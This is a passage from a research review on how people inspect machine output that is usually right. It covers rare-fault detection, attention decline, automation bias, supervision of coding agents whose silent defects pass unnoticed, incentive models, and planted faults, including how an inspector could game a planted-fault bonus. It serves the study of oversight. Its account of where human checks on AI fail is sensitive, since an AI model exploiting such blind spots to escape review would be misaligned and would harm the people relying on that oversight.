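Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue ones rarer for some participants. Those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Warning people that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent this, and neither did paying them to be consistent.

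In one of the seven studies, participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 written research proposals. After 96 proposals, Levari and colleagues made unethical ones rarer for some participants, who then rejected more of the ethically ambiguous ones. If reviewers of benefit decisions did the same, an agency could improve its system and still receive a steady number of complaints from them.

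Feedback seems to help determine which effect occurs. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories. Without feedback, people widened a category as its members became rare, and with feedback they narrowed it. In visual search, removing feedback usually weakens or eliminates the low-prevalence effect but doesn't reverse it. For example, people watching for road hazards became stricter about what counted as a hazard when hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback.

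How clearly a fault is defined probably matters as well. Levari and colleagues found the change in borderline cases, such as bluish-purple dots, whereas a tool is either present in a photograph or absent. An official who reviews decisions seldom learns whether she judged them correctly. She may therefore be less strict about what counts as a fault than laboratory figures suggest, and may object more often to borderline decisions as bad ones become rare. But the hospital study suggests that she could still miss clear faults, because radiologists in routine screening rarely get immediate feedback either.

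### Attention over a long watch

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching for occasional brief signals detected fewer of them as time went on. In his clock test, they watched a pointer that moved in single steps and reported any double step. The decline, usually called the vigilance decrement, was clear after the first half hour, according to a history of the research (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Giving people a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove it, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

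Researchers still disagree about whether people on a long watch become less able to recognise signals or less willing to report them. In the 1960s, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people became less willing to report signals but did not lose sensitivity, the ability to recognise them. Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell. A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues found that sensitivity declined in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, with an average effect size of 0.71.

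Thomson and colleagues later argued that many apparent losses of sensitivity, the ability to tell faults from non-faults, are artefacts. An inspector might catch 90% of faults in her first hour and 80% in her third, and almost never raise a false alarm. If she had become more reluctant to report faults, her false alarms should have fallen too, but they were already near zero and had little room to fall. The usual calculation therefore shows a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch for words naming four-legged animals, and added words for other creatures to tempt them into false alarms. When they compared only the targets with these added words, people had become more reluctant to respond but no less sensitive.

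Klein and Feltmate accept that near-zero false alarm rates can make sensitivity appear to decline when it hasn't, but they don't think this justifies concluding that sensitivity never declines. In a different analysis of one large data set, the apparent loss of sensitivity was explained by lapses, in which people failed to respond at all. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in performance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers have not settled its cause.

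Some studies find no decline in performance over time. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, people watched a stream of digits and pressed a key for every digit except one. In the more demanding version, they correctly held back on 59% of those exceptions in the first block of trials and 50% in the fourth. In the less demanding version, the figures were 65% and 66%. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the decline may not occur when professionals read real mammograms, perhaps because finding signs of disease is motivating in itself.

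How long the signal lasts may matter more for inspectors. By 1971, Broadbent had concluded that people's detection rate does not fall over time if signals stay in view instead of vanishing after a moment. An inspector's detection rate may therefore hold up better when she reads case files, which stay in front of her until she closes them, than when she watches a live feed of an AI agent's actions.

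Mind wandering may help explain why people miss targets both during long watches and when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After one in four searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially if targets were rare. The statistical models that best predicted these misses included mind wandering but not prevalence.

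Dewis and colleagues had expected mind wandering to explain some of the low-prevalence effect, and were surprised that it seemed to explain most of it. They conclude that prevalence probably also has a direct effect, and the participants' response times support this. When no target was present, people whose minds wandered took longer to say so, but people in the low-prevalence group answered faster, so mind wandering cannot explain their speed. The study also did not control whose mind wandered, so something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

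### Faults of an unexpected kind

An alert inspector can look straight at something strange and not notice it because she is concentrating on something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans. In the last scan they inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

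A radiologist who overlooks a gorilla while looking for nodules has not necessarily done her job badly, since the gorilla is medically irrelevant. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of the research, also covers studies in which the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large breast mass. Expertise offers only partial protection. The radiologists did better than the novices who saw Drew's scans, none of whom noticed the gorilla, but *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that expertise can sometimes make inattentional blindness worse.

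The same thing happens when people read. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained an out-of-place sentence. For some physicians it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them noticed it. For the others it was a normal finding from an eye examination, placed in the middle of a description of the patient's bones, and only 21.7% noticed it.

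Colleagues who knew that a report contained an inserted sentence easily found it when they looked. Some physicians may have noticed the sentence without mentioning it, so the true detection rates could be higher. But inspectors also have to report what they find, and only one physician wrote that they would contact the radiology department about the sentence.

A misplaced sentence that sounds medical is a fairly realistic fault. If software copied a line from one patient's record into another's, the line would probably have the right style and a plausible subject. A reviewer checking whether the diagnosis justified the treatment could read it without noticing the error, because the line was irrelevant to her question. A checklist can help her find the faults it lists, but it may also draw her attention away from others.

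### From search displays to logs and case files

Miss rates measured with letters of the alphabet and photographs cannot predict how often a reviewer will misjudge whether a medical letter supports a claim. Someone searching for a T knows exactly what it looks like, but the reviewer has to interpret the medical letter and may need to compare it with another document. Signal detection theory can describe both kinds of judgement.

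Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the problem because many give feedback after every trial, which strengthens the low-prevalence effect. Most inspectors do not get such feedback. But experiments may also understate the problem. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis had targets in 2–5% of trials, whereas only about 0.3% of screening mammograms show a tumour. Dewis and colleagues add that a T may be easy to spot even when someone is daydreaming, while a weapon hidden in luggage may not be.

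Watching a log as a system writes it is like searching the drifting shapes in the 2024 experiment, because new entries keep arriving and nobody declares the search finished. But a log entry may be faulty only because of an earlier one, as when an agent pays the same invoice twice, whereas the shapes in the experiment did not depend on one another.

For case files, the closest evidence comes from the ethics proposals and the radiology reports, because both involved reading and professional judgement. Levari and colleagues measured how people's standards moved, and Kates and colleagues measured whether physicians noticed one odd sentence. Neither study measured how often reviewers pass ordinary faults in written decisions as those faults become rarer. It is reasonable to expect reviewers of case files to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, but Wolfe and colleagues' 30% should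 not be treated as an estimate of that share.

### Remedies and planted faults

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. Since people often stop before they have looked everywhere, researchers used an eye tracker to show them which parts of a display they had not yet examined, but this did not help (*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*). Neither making people wait before answering nor showing them half of the display at a time removed the effect. Having two people search the same display helped in some studies but not in others, and it doubles the work.

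Other methods reduce misses but increase false alarms. Kunar and colleagues asked people without medical training to look for cancers in mammograms. The researchers falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change. When other participants received false feedback about both kinds of mistake, false alarms rose and misses did not fall. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people searching for letters but not those searching mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce missed cancers.

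Another team eliminated the effect by asking people to pick, on every trial, the item that looked most like the target. But this method produces a suspect even when no target is present. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether their suspect was the target, the effect returned.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, including slower responses and joint searches by two people. Only one increased detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That method interrupted the search with short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also raised false alarms.

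Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, developed this method by scattering planted faults (known faults inserted among real items) through the task. In the first of four experiments, students searched 250 displays for a T among Ls, and 25 of the displays contained one. Some students also got 50 planted Ts at random points and were shown where each one was afterward. These students found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Grouping the extra trials in the middle of the task worked about equally well.

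In the second experiment, 160 people searched for either a T or an O. People improved more at finding a letter the more often the researchers planted it. When every planted target was the same letter, people became no better at finding the other letter.

In the third experiment, planted targets raised the share of real targets that people found from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking suggested that people found more because they first examined items that resembled the letter they had seen most often among the planted targets. They did not examine more items before deciding that a display had no target.

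In the fourth experiment, planted targets helped even when people got no feedback on them, but then only with the letter that was planted more often. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making a particular target seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because an inspector who misses a planted fault can't learn from it unless someone points it out. They also suspect that planting improves sensitivity, since misses fell and false alarms did not rise. But false alarms were too rare to calculate sensitivity in the usual way, so the problem Thomson and colleagues identified in vigilance research could affect this conclusion too.

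Planting faults also adds to reviewers' work. In the first experiment, adding 50 displays with targets raised the share containing a target from 10% to 25% and increased the work by a fifth. To reach 25% among 100,000 files with 1,000 real faults, an agency would need to add 32,000 files with planted faults, increasing the work by almost a third. If it planted only wrong diagnosis codes, the experiments suggest that its reviewers might not get better at noticing a missing medical letter.

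Airport security already uses a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns, explosives and other threats into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who reports one learns at once that it was artificial. Many countries require the method, mainly to train screeners and monitor their work. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to take further training.

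Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted Threat Image Projection detected more threats than airports that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But real threats vary far more in appearance than Ts and Os, and it may be impractical to plant every kind often enough. Some research suggests that people can search for a broad category such as weapons, in which case a planted gun might help a screener notice a knife. Becker and colleagues say this needs testing with more realistic images. The system's performance data are classified, so outside researchers cannot easily find out how well it works or which settings work best.

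## How do people check a machine that is usually right?

Most participants in search experiments look for faults unaided, but an official who reviews a machine's decisions sees its answer before she starts, and that answer is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough independent checking, and it leads to two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines a commission error as following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error as failing to act because the machine did not prompt any action.

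Suppose a benefits office uses software that recommends a decision on each claim and warns staff about suspicious ones. An official makes a commission error if she accepts a recommended refusal even though the medical letter in the file contradicts it. If she never opens a file containing an obvious mistake because the software gave no warning, she makes an omission error. A miss rate covers only the faulty items that an inspector examines, so it leaves out every file she never opened.

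In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automation in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. On this view, an official who accepts a recommendation without checking it may be attending to something else rather than placing special faith in the machine.

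### Experiments with professionals

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the design of a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

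That gap may overstate the damage done by wrong suggestions, since part of it could come from right suggestions improving people's ratings. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and 30% of the last 40 were wrong, which is probably more than a hospital would tolerate.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports a much smaller problem in a 2026 trial where pathologists made diagnoses both with and without AI help. In 32 observations, or 0.6% of the total, their accuracy fell after they saw the AI's output, and only 12 of those met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. But the 0.6% is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI may have been right. If a machine is wrong in 1% of cases, people who copy all its mistakes can lose accuracy in at most 1% of cases. A low rate of harm can therefore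 reflect a reliable machine rather than careful checking.

How often people follow wrong advice also varies between groups and tasks. Participants in the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, who were mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting these less than correct ones. The study contrasts this with an experiment by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice.

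The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight stops a machine from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking then chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring or lending to them. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well.

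Some professionals chose without AI. Others saw grades from either a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" AI, which ignored both. The researchers told them which one they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who chose alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI and became a preference for men among those who used the generic one. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians. People passed on some of the AI's discrimination even though they had been warned and were completely free to overrule it.

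Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. Even when the AI's overall grades clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The two findings are compatible because a recommendation that has little effect on any one choice can still produce a pattern of discrimination across thousands of choices.

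In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals discussed how they made such decisions. They put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They also said they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions.

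### Does it help to show more of the machine?

The generic AI's discrimination in that experiment was visible on the screen, which listed each applicant's characteristics with a grade beside each one. A professional could see plus signs next to "male" and minus signs next to "female", yet people were no less willing to follow this AI than the fair one.

In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model, and some could see how it calculated its answer. People who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them. Someone following the arithmetic may not ask whether the price makes sense for an unusual apartment.

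Later studies of medical decisions give little reason to expect explanations to solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-rays saw an AI's decision and a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). These figures combine the effects of the decision and the heatmap, so it is unclear from them whether the heatmap helped.

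*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify. An explanation should therefore be more useful if it gives an inspector something she can quickly check than if it only makes the answer sound reasonable.

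Citations seem to help people check an AI system's answer, because a reader can compare it with the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested citations with 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

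In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and the AI disagreed. When physicians thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign support at random. Physicians who were already losing confidence in their answer may have been quicker to see support for the AI's.

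The physicians had good reason to give weight to the sources. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support for the AI's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Relying more on answers with apparent support therefore improves average accuracy, but it lets through wrong answers with convincing sources. To catch those, an inspector needs evidence that does not come from the machine.

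People can also mistake a machine's agreement for independent confirmation. Suppose a doctor suspects a disease because of a blood test, and an AI that has read the same test agrees with her. If she treats this as a second opinion, she counts the test twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that such double counting can lead people to make worse decisions with an informative recommendation than they would have made alone. In principle, a list of the evidence behind a recommendation could help the doctor avoid this, even without an explanation of how the AI weighed that evidence.

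### Supervising software agents

AI agents that write software give their supervisors plenty to inspect, including plans, reasoning, code and test results. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 36 programmers felt confident while missing silent defects. Each programmer supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and contained a defect that the check missed in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

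Participants readily noticed defects that made the check fail. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, which did not make the check fail, for which the researchers had results. A silent defect makes an omission error more likely because nothing prompts the supervisor to look further. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place.

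They had not simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the required check, but in 23 cases they did only generic things, such as rerunning the example supplied or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they tested a risk connected with the task's requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. (They fixed two more defects by other routes.)

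In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. To choose that test, a participant had to think about how refunds could go wrong. Participants who fixed silent defects spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not.

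Participants improved after seeing how their first three programs had performed, fixing 51% of silent defects in the second half of the experiment compared with 28% in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but seemed to choose and interpret them better. A visible failure may also have made them more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The 11 cases came from only six people, so this result is tentative.

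Professional developers describe similar habits. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Most rarely watched an agent while it worked. They divided large jobs into small tasks, waited for the result and then reviewed it, often with one of four shortcuts:

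- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file names or the names of functions for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject well enough to judge.

One developer read every line of a new feature, thought the code "looked legit", and released it, despite not having known the programming language a month earlier. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. That could be the double counting that Amin and colleagues describe, since both agents may have learned the same mistake from the same material.

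The developers gave practical reasons for not checking everything. Agents produced a lot of code, and it took longer to read than the developers' own. One developer compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Each time an agent fixed a problem, it might also change something else, so the developer had to review everything again. Some still read closely when a mistake would matter. One approved every line of code for a larger system because colleagues would ask exactly how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

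The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and mostly concerned small tasks, so they provide little evidence of how people supervise agents that work alone for hours. Agents that stop to ask for permission create a different problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention to them.

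### When is it reasonable to check less?

Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about developers' shortcuts. One saw risky habits and another saw ways of coping. They eventually agreed that developers need imperfect methods to do a good enough review, and that the shortcuts are not lazy. This fairly describes why developers use shortcuts, but it does not establish which ones are safe.

Less checking can make sense when errors are rare, unless each error is very costly. Suppose a five-minute review costs $5 and catches 90% of wrongful insurance denials, and each wrongful denial costs a patient $350. If 10% of denials are wrongful, a review prevents an average loss of $31.50, well above its cost. If 0.1% are wrongful, it prevents an average loss of only about 32 cents. Even at that lower error rate, the review would be worthwhile if each wrongful denial cost the patient $50,000.

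The calculation includes the patient's loss, but the reviewer and her employer may not bear that loss. A developer who skims the code of a private prototype mainly risks his own time, while an insurance doctor who skims a denial saves her own time at the patient's risk. She may therefore check less than the calculation justifies, even if she is neither tired nor distracted.

People can also check less without deciding to. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One knowingly skipped checks and called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Someone who knows she skipped a check can tell her employer or return to the file later, but the programmers who missed a defect while rating their confidence at 4 or 5 had no reason to do either.

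*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people make less effort when an AI gives a confident prediction. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The best arrangement in the study let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people with its prediction. This spares people checks that seldom find anything, but nobody would review the AI's confident mistakes.

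### What it costs to keep an inspector checking

An employer who wants an inspector to check more than she otherwise would has to motivate her. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that this becomes more expensive as the machine improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, part of the business school where they work, a company might respond by delaying a better AI system, relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Bastani and Cachon recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know what to check.

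Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general version of the argument. Let p be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong. The inspector chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs her c(e) and gives her a probability q(e) of catching and correcting a wrong output. If she receives a payment R for every item that is correct in the end, her expected gain per item is:

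R[1 − p + p·q(e)] − c(e)

She receives R whenever the machine is right, whether or not she looks. Her effort changes her pay only in the share p of cases where the machine is wrong. A little more effort therefore raises her expected pay at the rate R·p·q′(e) and her costs at the rate c′(e). She stops where the two are equal, which means that the employer must set:

R = c′(e) / [p·q′(e)]

For any fixed effort, c′(e) and q′(e) stay the same as p shrinks, so R grows in proportion to 1/p. Since she receives R for nearly every item, her expected pay grows in the same way. Yin and colleagues express this as a minimum expected pay of C/p, where the constant C depends on the effort required.

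Suppose that an inspector who exerts effort e catches a fraction q(e) = e of the machine's errors, and that her effort costs her e² dollars per item. At half effort, she catches half of the errors at a cost of 25 cents per item. To keep her at that level, R, her pay for each correct item, must be $1/p, where p is the machine's error rate. If p is 10%, she receives $10 for each correct item, or $9.50 per item on average, and the employer pays $190 for each error she catches. If p is 0.1%, she receives $1,000 for each correct item, or $999.50 per item on average, for the same effort, and the employer pays about $2 million for each error she catches. No employer would pay that, so in practice her effort would fall.

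The result depends on pay never falling below zero. An employer who could fine the inspector would not face rising costs. At p = 0.1%, a fine of $1,000 for each error that gets through would give her the same incentive, and she would lose only 50 cents per item in fines on average. A wage of 75 cents per item would cover both the fines and her effort. But few employees would accept a job in which one missed error could cost them $1,000, and many could not pay.

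More complicated pay rules might also cost less. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule that depends only on accuracy, pay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. For a risk-neutral inspector, that minimum triples between p = 10% and p = 0.1%, instead of rising a hundredfold. Their model holds the number of items fixed while p falls. If the employer could judge larger batches as the machine improved, costs need not rise at all. At p = 0.1%, a bonus of about $1,650 for every error-free batch of 1,000 items would keep the inspector at half effort for about $1 per item. But someone would have to inspect all 1,000 items for the employer to know that the batch had no errors.

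AI can also make careful work more expensive for employers by making passable work easier. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) model a worwho is paid only if the work succeeds. Suppose that careful work takes effort she values at $10 and always succeeds, while passable work takes effort she values at $6 and succeeds 80% of the time. She will work carefully only if the wage is at least $20. If AI reduces the two values to $9 and $2, both kinds of work become easier, but the wage needed for careful work rises to $35. Fahn and colleagues conclude that some firms will stop paying for careful work and redesign the job around passable results. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, Colliard and Zhao (2025) describe a related effect in finance, where better AI makes investments more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks.

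### A bonus for planted faults

Yin and colleagues propose paying the inspector for catching planted faults. The employer makes the machine give a wrong answer on a randomly chosen share ρ of items, and pays a bonus b each time she corrects one. For an inspector who is indifferent to risk, effort now raises expected pay at the rate ρ·b·q′(e), so she chooses the effort at which:

ρ·b·q′(e) = c′(e)

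The machine's error rate p does not appear in this equation. In the example above, the employer can keep the inspector at half effort by planting faults in 5% of items and paying $20 for each one she corrects. Her bonuses then average 50 cents per item, whether the machine is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%. Planting faults in 1% of items and paying $100 for each correction would waste less of her time on artificial cases, but an inspector who dislikes uncertain pay would want a larger bonus.

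Planting faults also makes faults less rare, which should help inspectors notice them, as in the search experiments described earlier. The bonus adds a financial reason to keep looking.

The bonus scheme depends on the inspector being unable to tell planted faults from real ones. In the model of Yin and colleagues, she chooses her effort before she knows which items are planted. Suppose instead that she has 1,000 items, 50 with planted faults, and can see at a glance that all 50 are among 100 slightly odd-looking ones. She can examine those 100 with full effort, ignore the other 900, and collect $1,000 in bonuses, compared with $500 for inspecting everything at half effort. The employer would see from the records that she caught every planted fault, but she would catch only about one in twenty of the real faults if these were spread evenly over the other items.

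An inspector could learn to recognise planted faults if a script produced them all in the same way, or if they were cruder than the machine's own mistakes. Yin and colleagues mention the alternative of adding cases that the machine is known to get wrong, but consider it less suitable for their purpose because such cases may distort the data the employer is collecting. For an insurer or a benefits office, it might be better, since past mistakes uncovered on appeal would look real. But the collection would contain only kinds of mistake that somebody had already found.

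Even a planted fault that looks real may be much easier or harder to catch than the faults that matter. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, a difference the researchers had not noticed in their pilot. An employer who planted only easier faults would greatly overestimate how many of the harder ones its inspectors were catching.

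The bonus could also encourage false alarms. In the model, the inspector either corrects a wrong output or leaves the machine's answer in place, and she must supply the right answer to earn the bonus. But a reviewer who only marks items as faulty could collect every bonus by marking everything, unless the employer also penalised false alarms. To do that fairly, the employer would need to know which of the marked items were sound.

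Yin and colleagues have tested the scheme only in simulations, using data from an election survey and from research on proteins. It reduced the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on the election data and 70% on the protein data. The simulated workers chose their effort exactly according to the model, so these savings do not show how real inspectors would respond to the bonus. The model also assumes that inspectors are all alike, and that each knows how much extra effort improves her chance of catching an error. The programmers who felt sure of defective code did not seem to know how much extra effort would help them.

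## What happens when output outgrows the inspectors?

Even an alert, skilled and well-paid inspector can have more items than she can examine properly. When this happens, organisations tend to spend less time on each item and rarely stop work. Records from a patent office, health departments and courts show some of the consequences, because workloads there changed for reasons that had little to do with the items people were judging.

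### Less time for each patent

A US patent examiner decides whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. She spends about 19 hours on an average application. The Patent Office sets her time allowance by technical field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts it by roughly 10–15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner gets 45.1 hours per application at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. In compound tools, one of the simplest, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2 between the same grades.

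In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these promotions as a natural experiment, a situation in which outside events vary what researchers want to study. They tracked about 9,000 examiners and more than a million applications, and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so a promoted examiner should not have received better ones.

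As a patent examiner's review time fell by about half, the share of applications she granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the analysis accounted for her years of experience. The average grant rate was 68%.

Promotions also change pay and supervision, but these explain the pattern less well. Examiners also get pay rises within a grade, with no cut in hours, and their grant rates eventually fell during those years. The last two promotions let examiners sign off some or all of their own decisions, so weaker supervision might account for the increases there. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, when supervision stayed the same.

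Showing that the extra patents were mistakes is harder. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, and they offer indirect evidence that the extra patents were weaker. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. The patents they granted were also less likely to succeed at the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application.

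Time pressure pushed these examiners towards granting patents because US law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner who cannot state a reason to reject it must grant the patent. By contrast, when Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, denying was the quick option, so a doctor short of time would have been more likely to refuse a valid claim than to pay an invalid one. Whoever designs a review therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, which kind of mistake reviewers will make when they run out of time.

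### Later in the day, further down the list

Food-safety inspectors visit restaurants one after another, so their records show how inspections change over a day's work. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) analysed 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations at each successive inspection of the day, or about 9% fewer at the fourth than at the first. They cited 5.07% fewer when an inspection seemed likely to run past their usual finishing time, based on the length of the previous visit to the same place.

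Inspectors had little freedom to save the cleaner restaurants for the afternoon, and a further analysis did not support that explanation for the drop in citations. Ibanez and Toffel also assume that inspectors sometimes miss violations but do not invent them, because a citation needs evidence, so fewer citations mean more missed violations. The figures cannot show whether tired inspectors noticed fewer violations or noticed them and let them go. Ibanez and Toffel expected both, the second because a citation can start an argument with the restaurant's staff.

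Inspectors also cited 1.51% more violations at an establishment for each additional violation they had cited at the previous one. Two equally dirty kitchens could therefore get different reports, depending on how many violations the inspector had cited at the previous inspection.

The published version of the study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that inspectors could cite 11% more violations. In their online supplement, Ibanez and Toffel calculate this figure by removing the effects of the daily schedule and also doubling the extra strictness that follows a bad inspection, so it does not measure the share lost to fatigue. The supplement also reports that inspectors made five or more visits on only 426 of 6,880 working days. These workloads are too light to show how someone performs on her three-thousandth insurance claim.

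The same problem arises within a single review. Programmers often check one another's changes before adding them to a shared program, and the website GitHub lists the changed files in alphabetical order. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Enrico Fregnan and colleagues found that files near the top of the list received more comments than files further down, across 219,476 proposed changes to 138 projects. They then asked 106 people to review code containing two planted defects and varied which of the two faulty files came first. Position made no difference for one defect. For the other, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. If half the reviewers would find it when its file came first, about a quarter would find it when its file came last. A file's name could therefore affect how carefully people read it.

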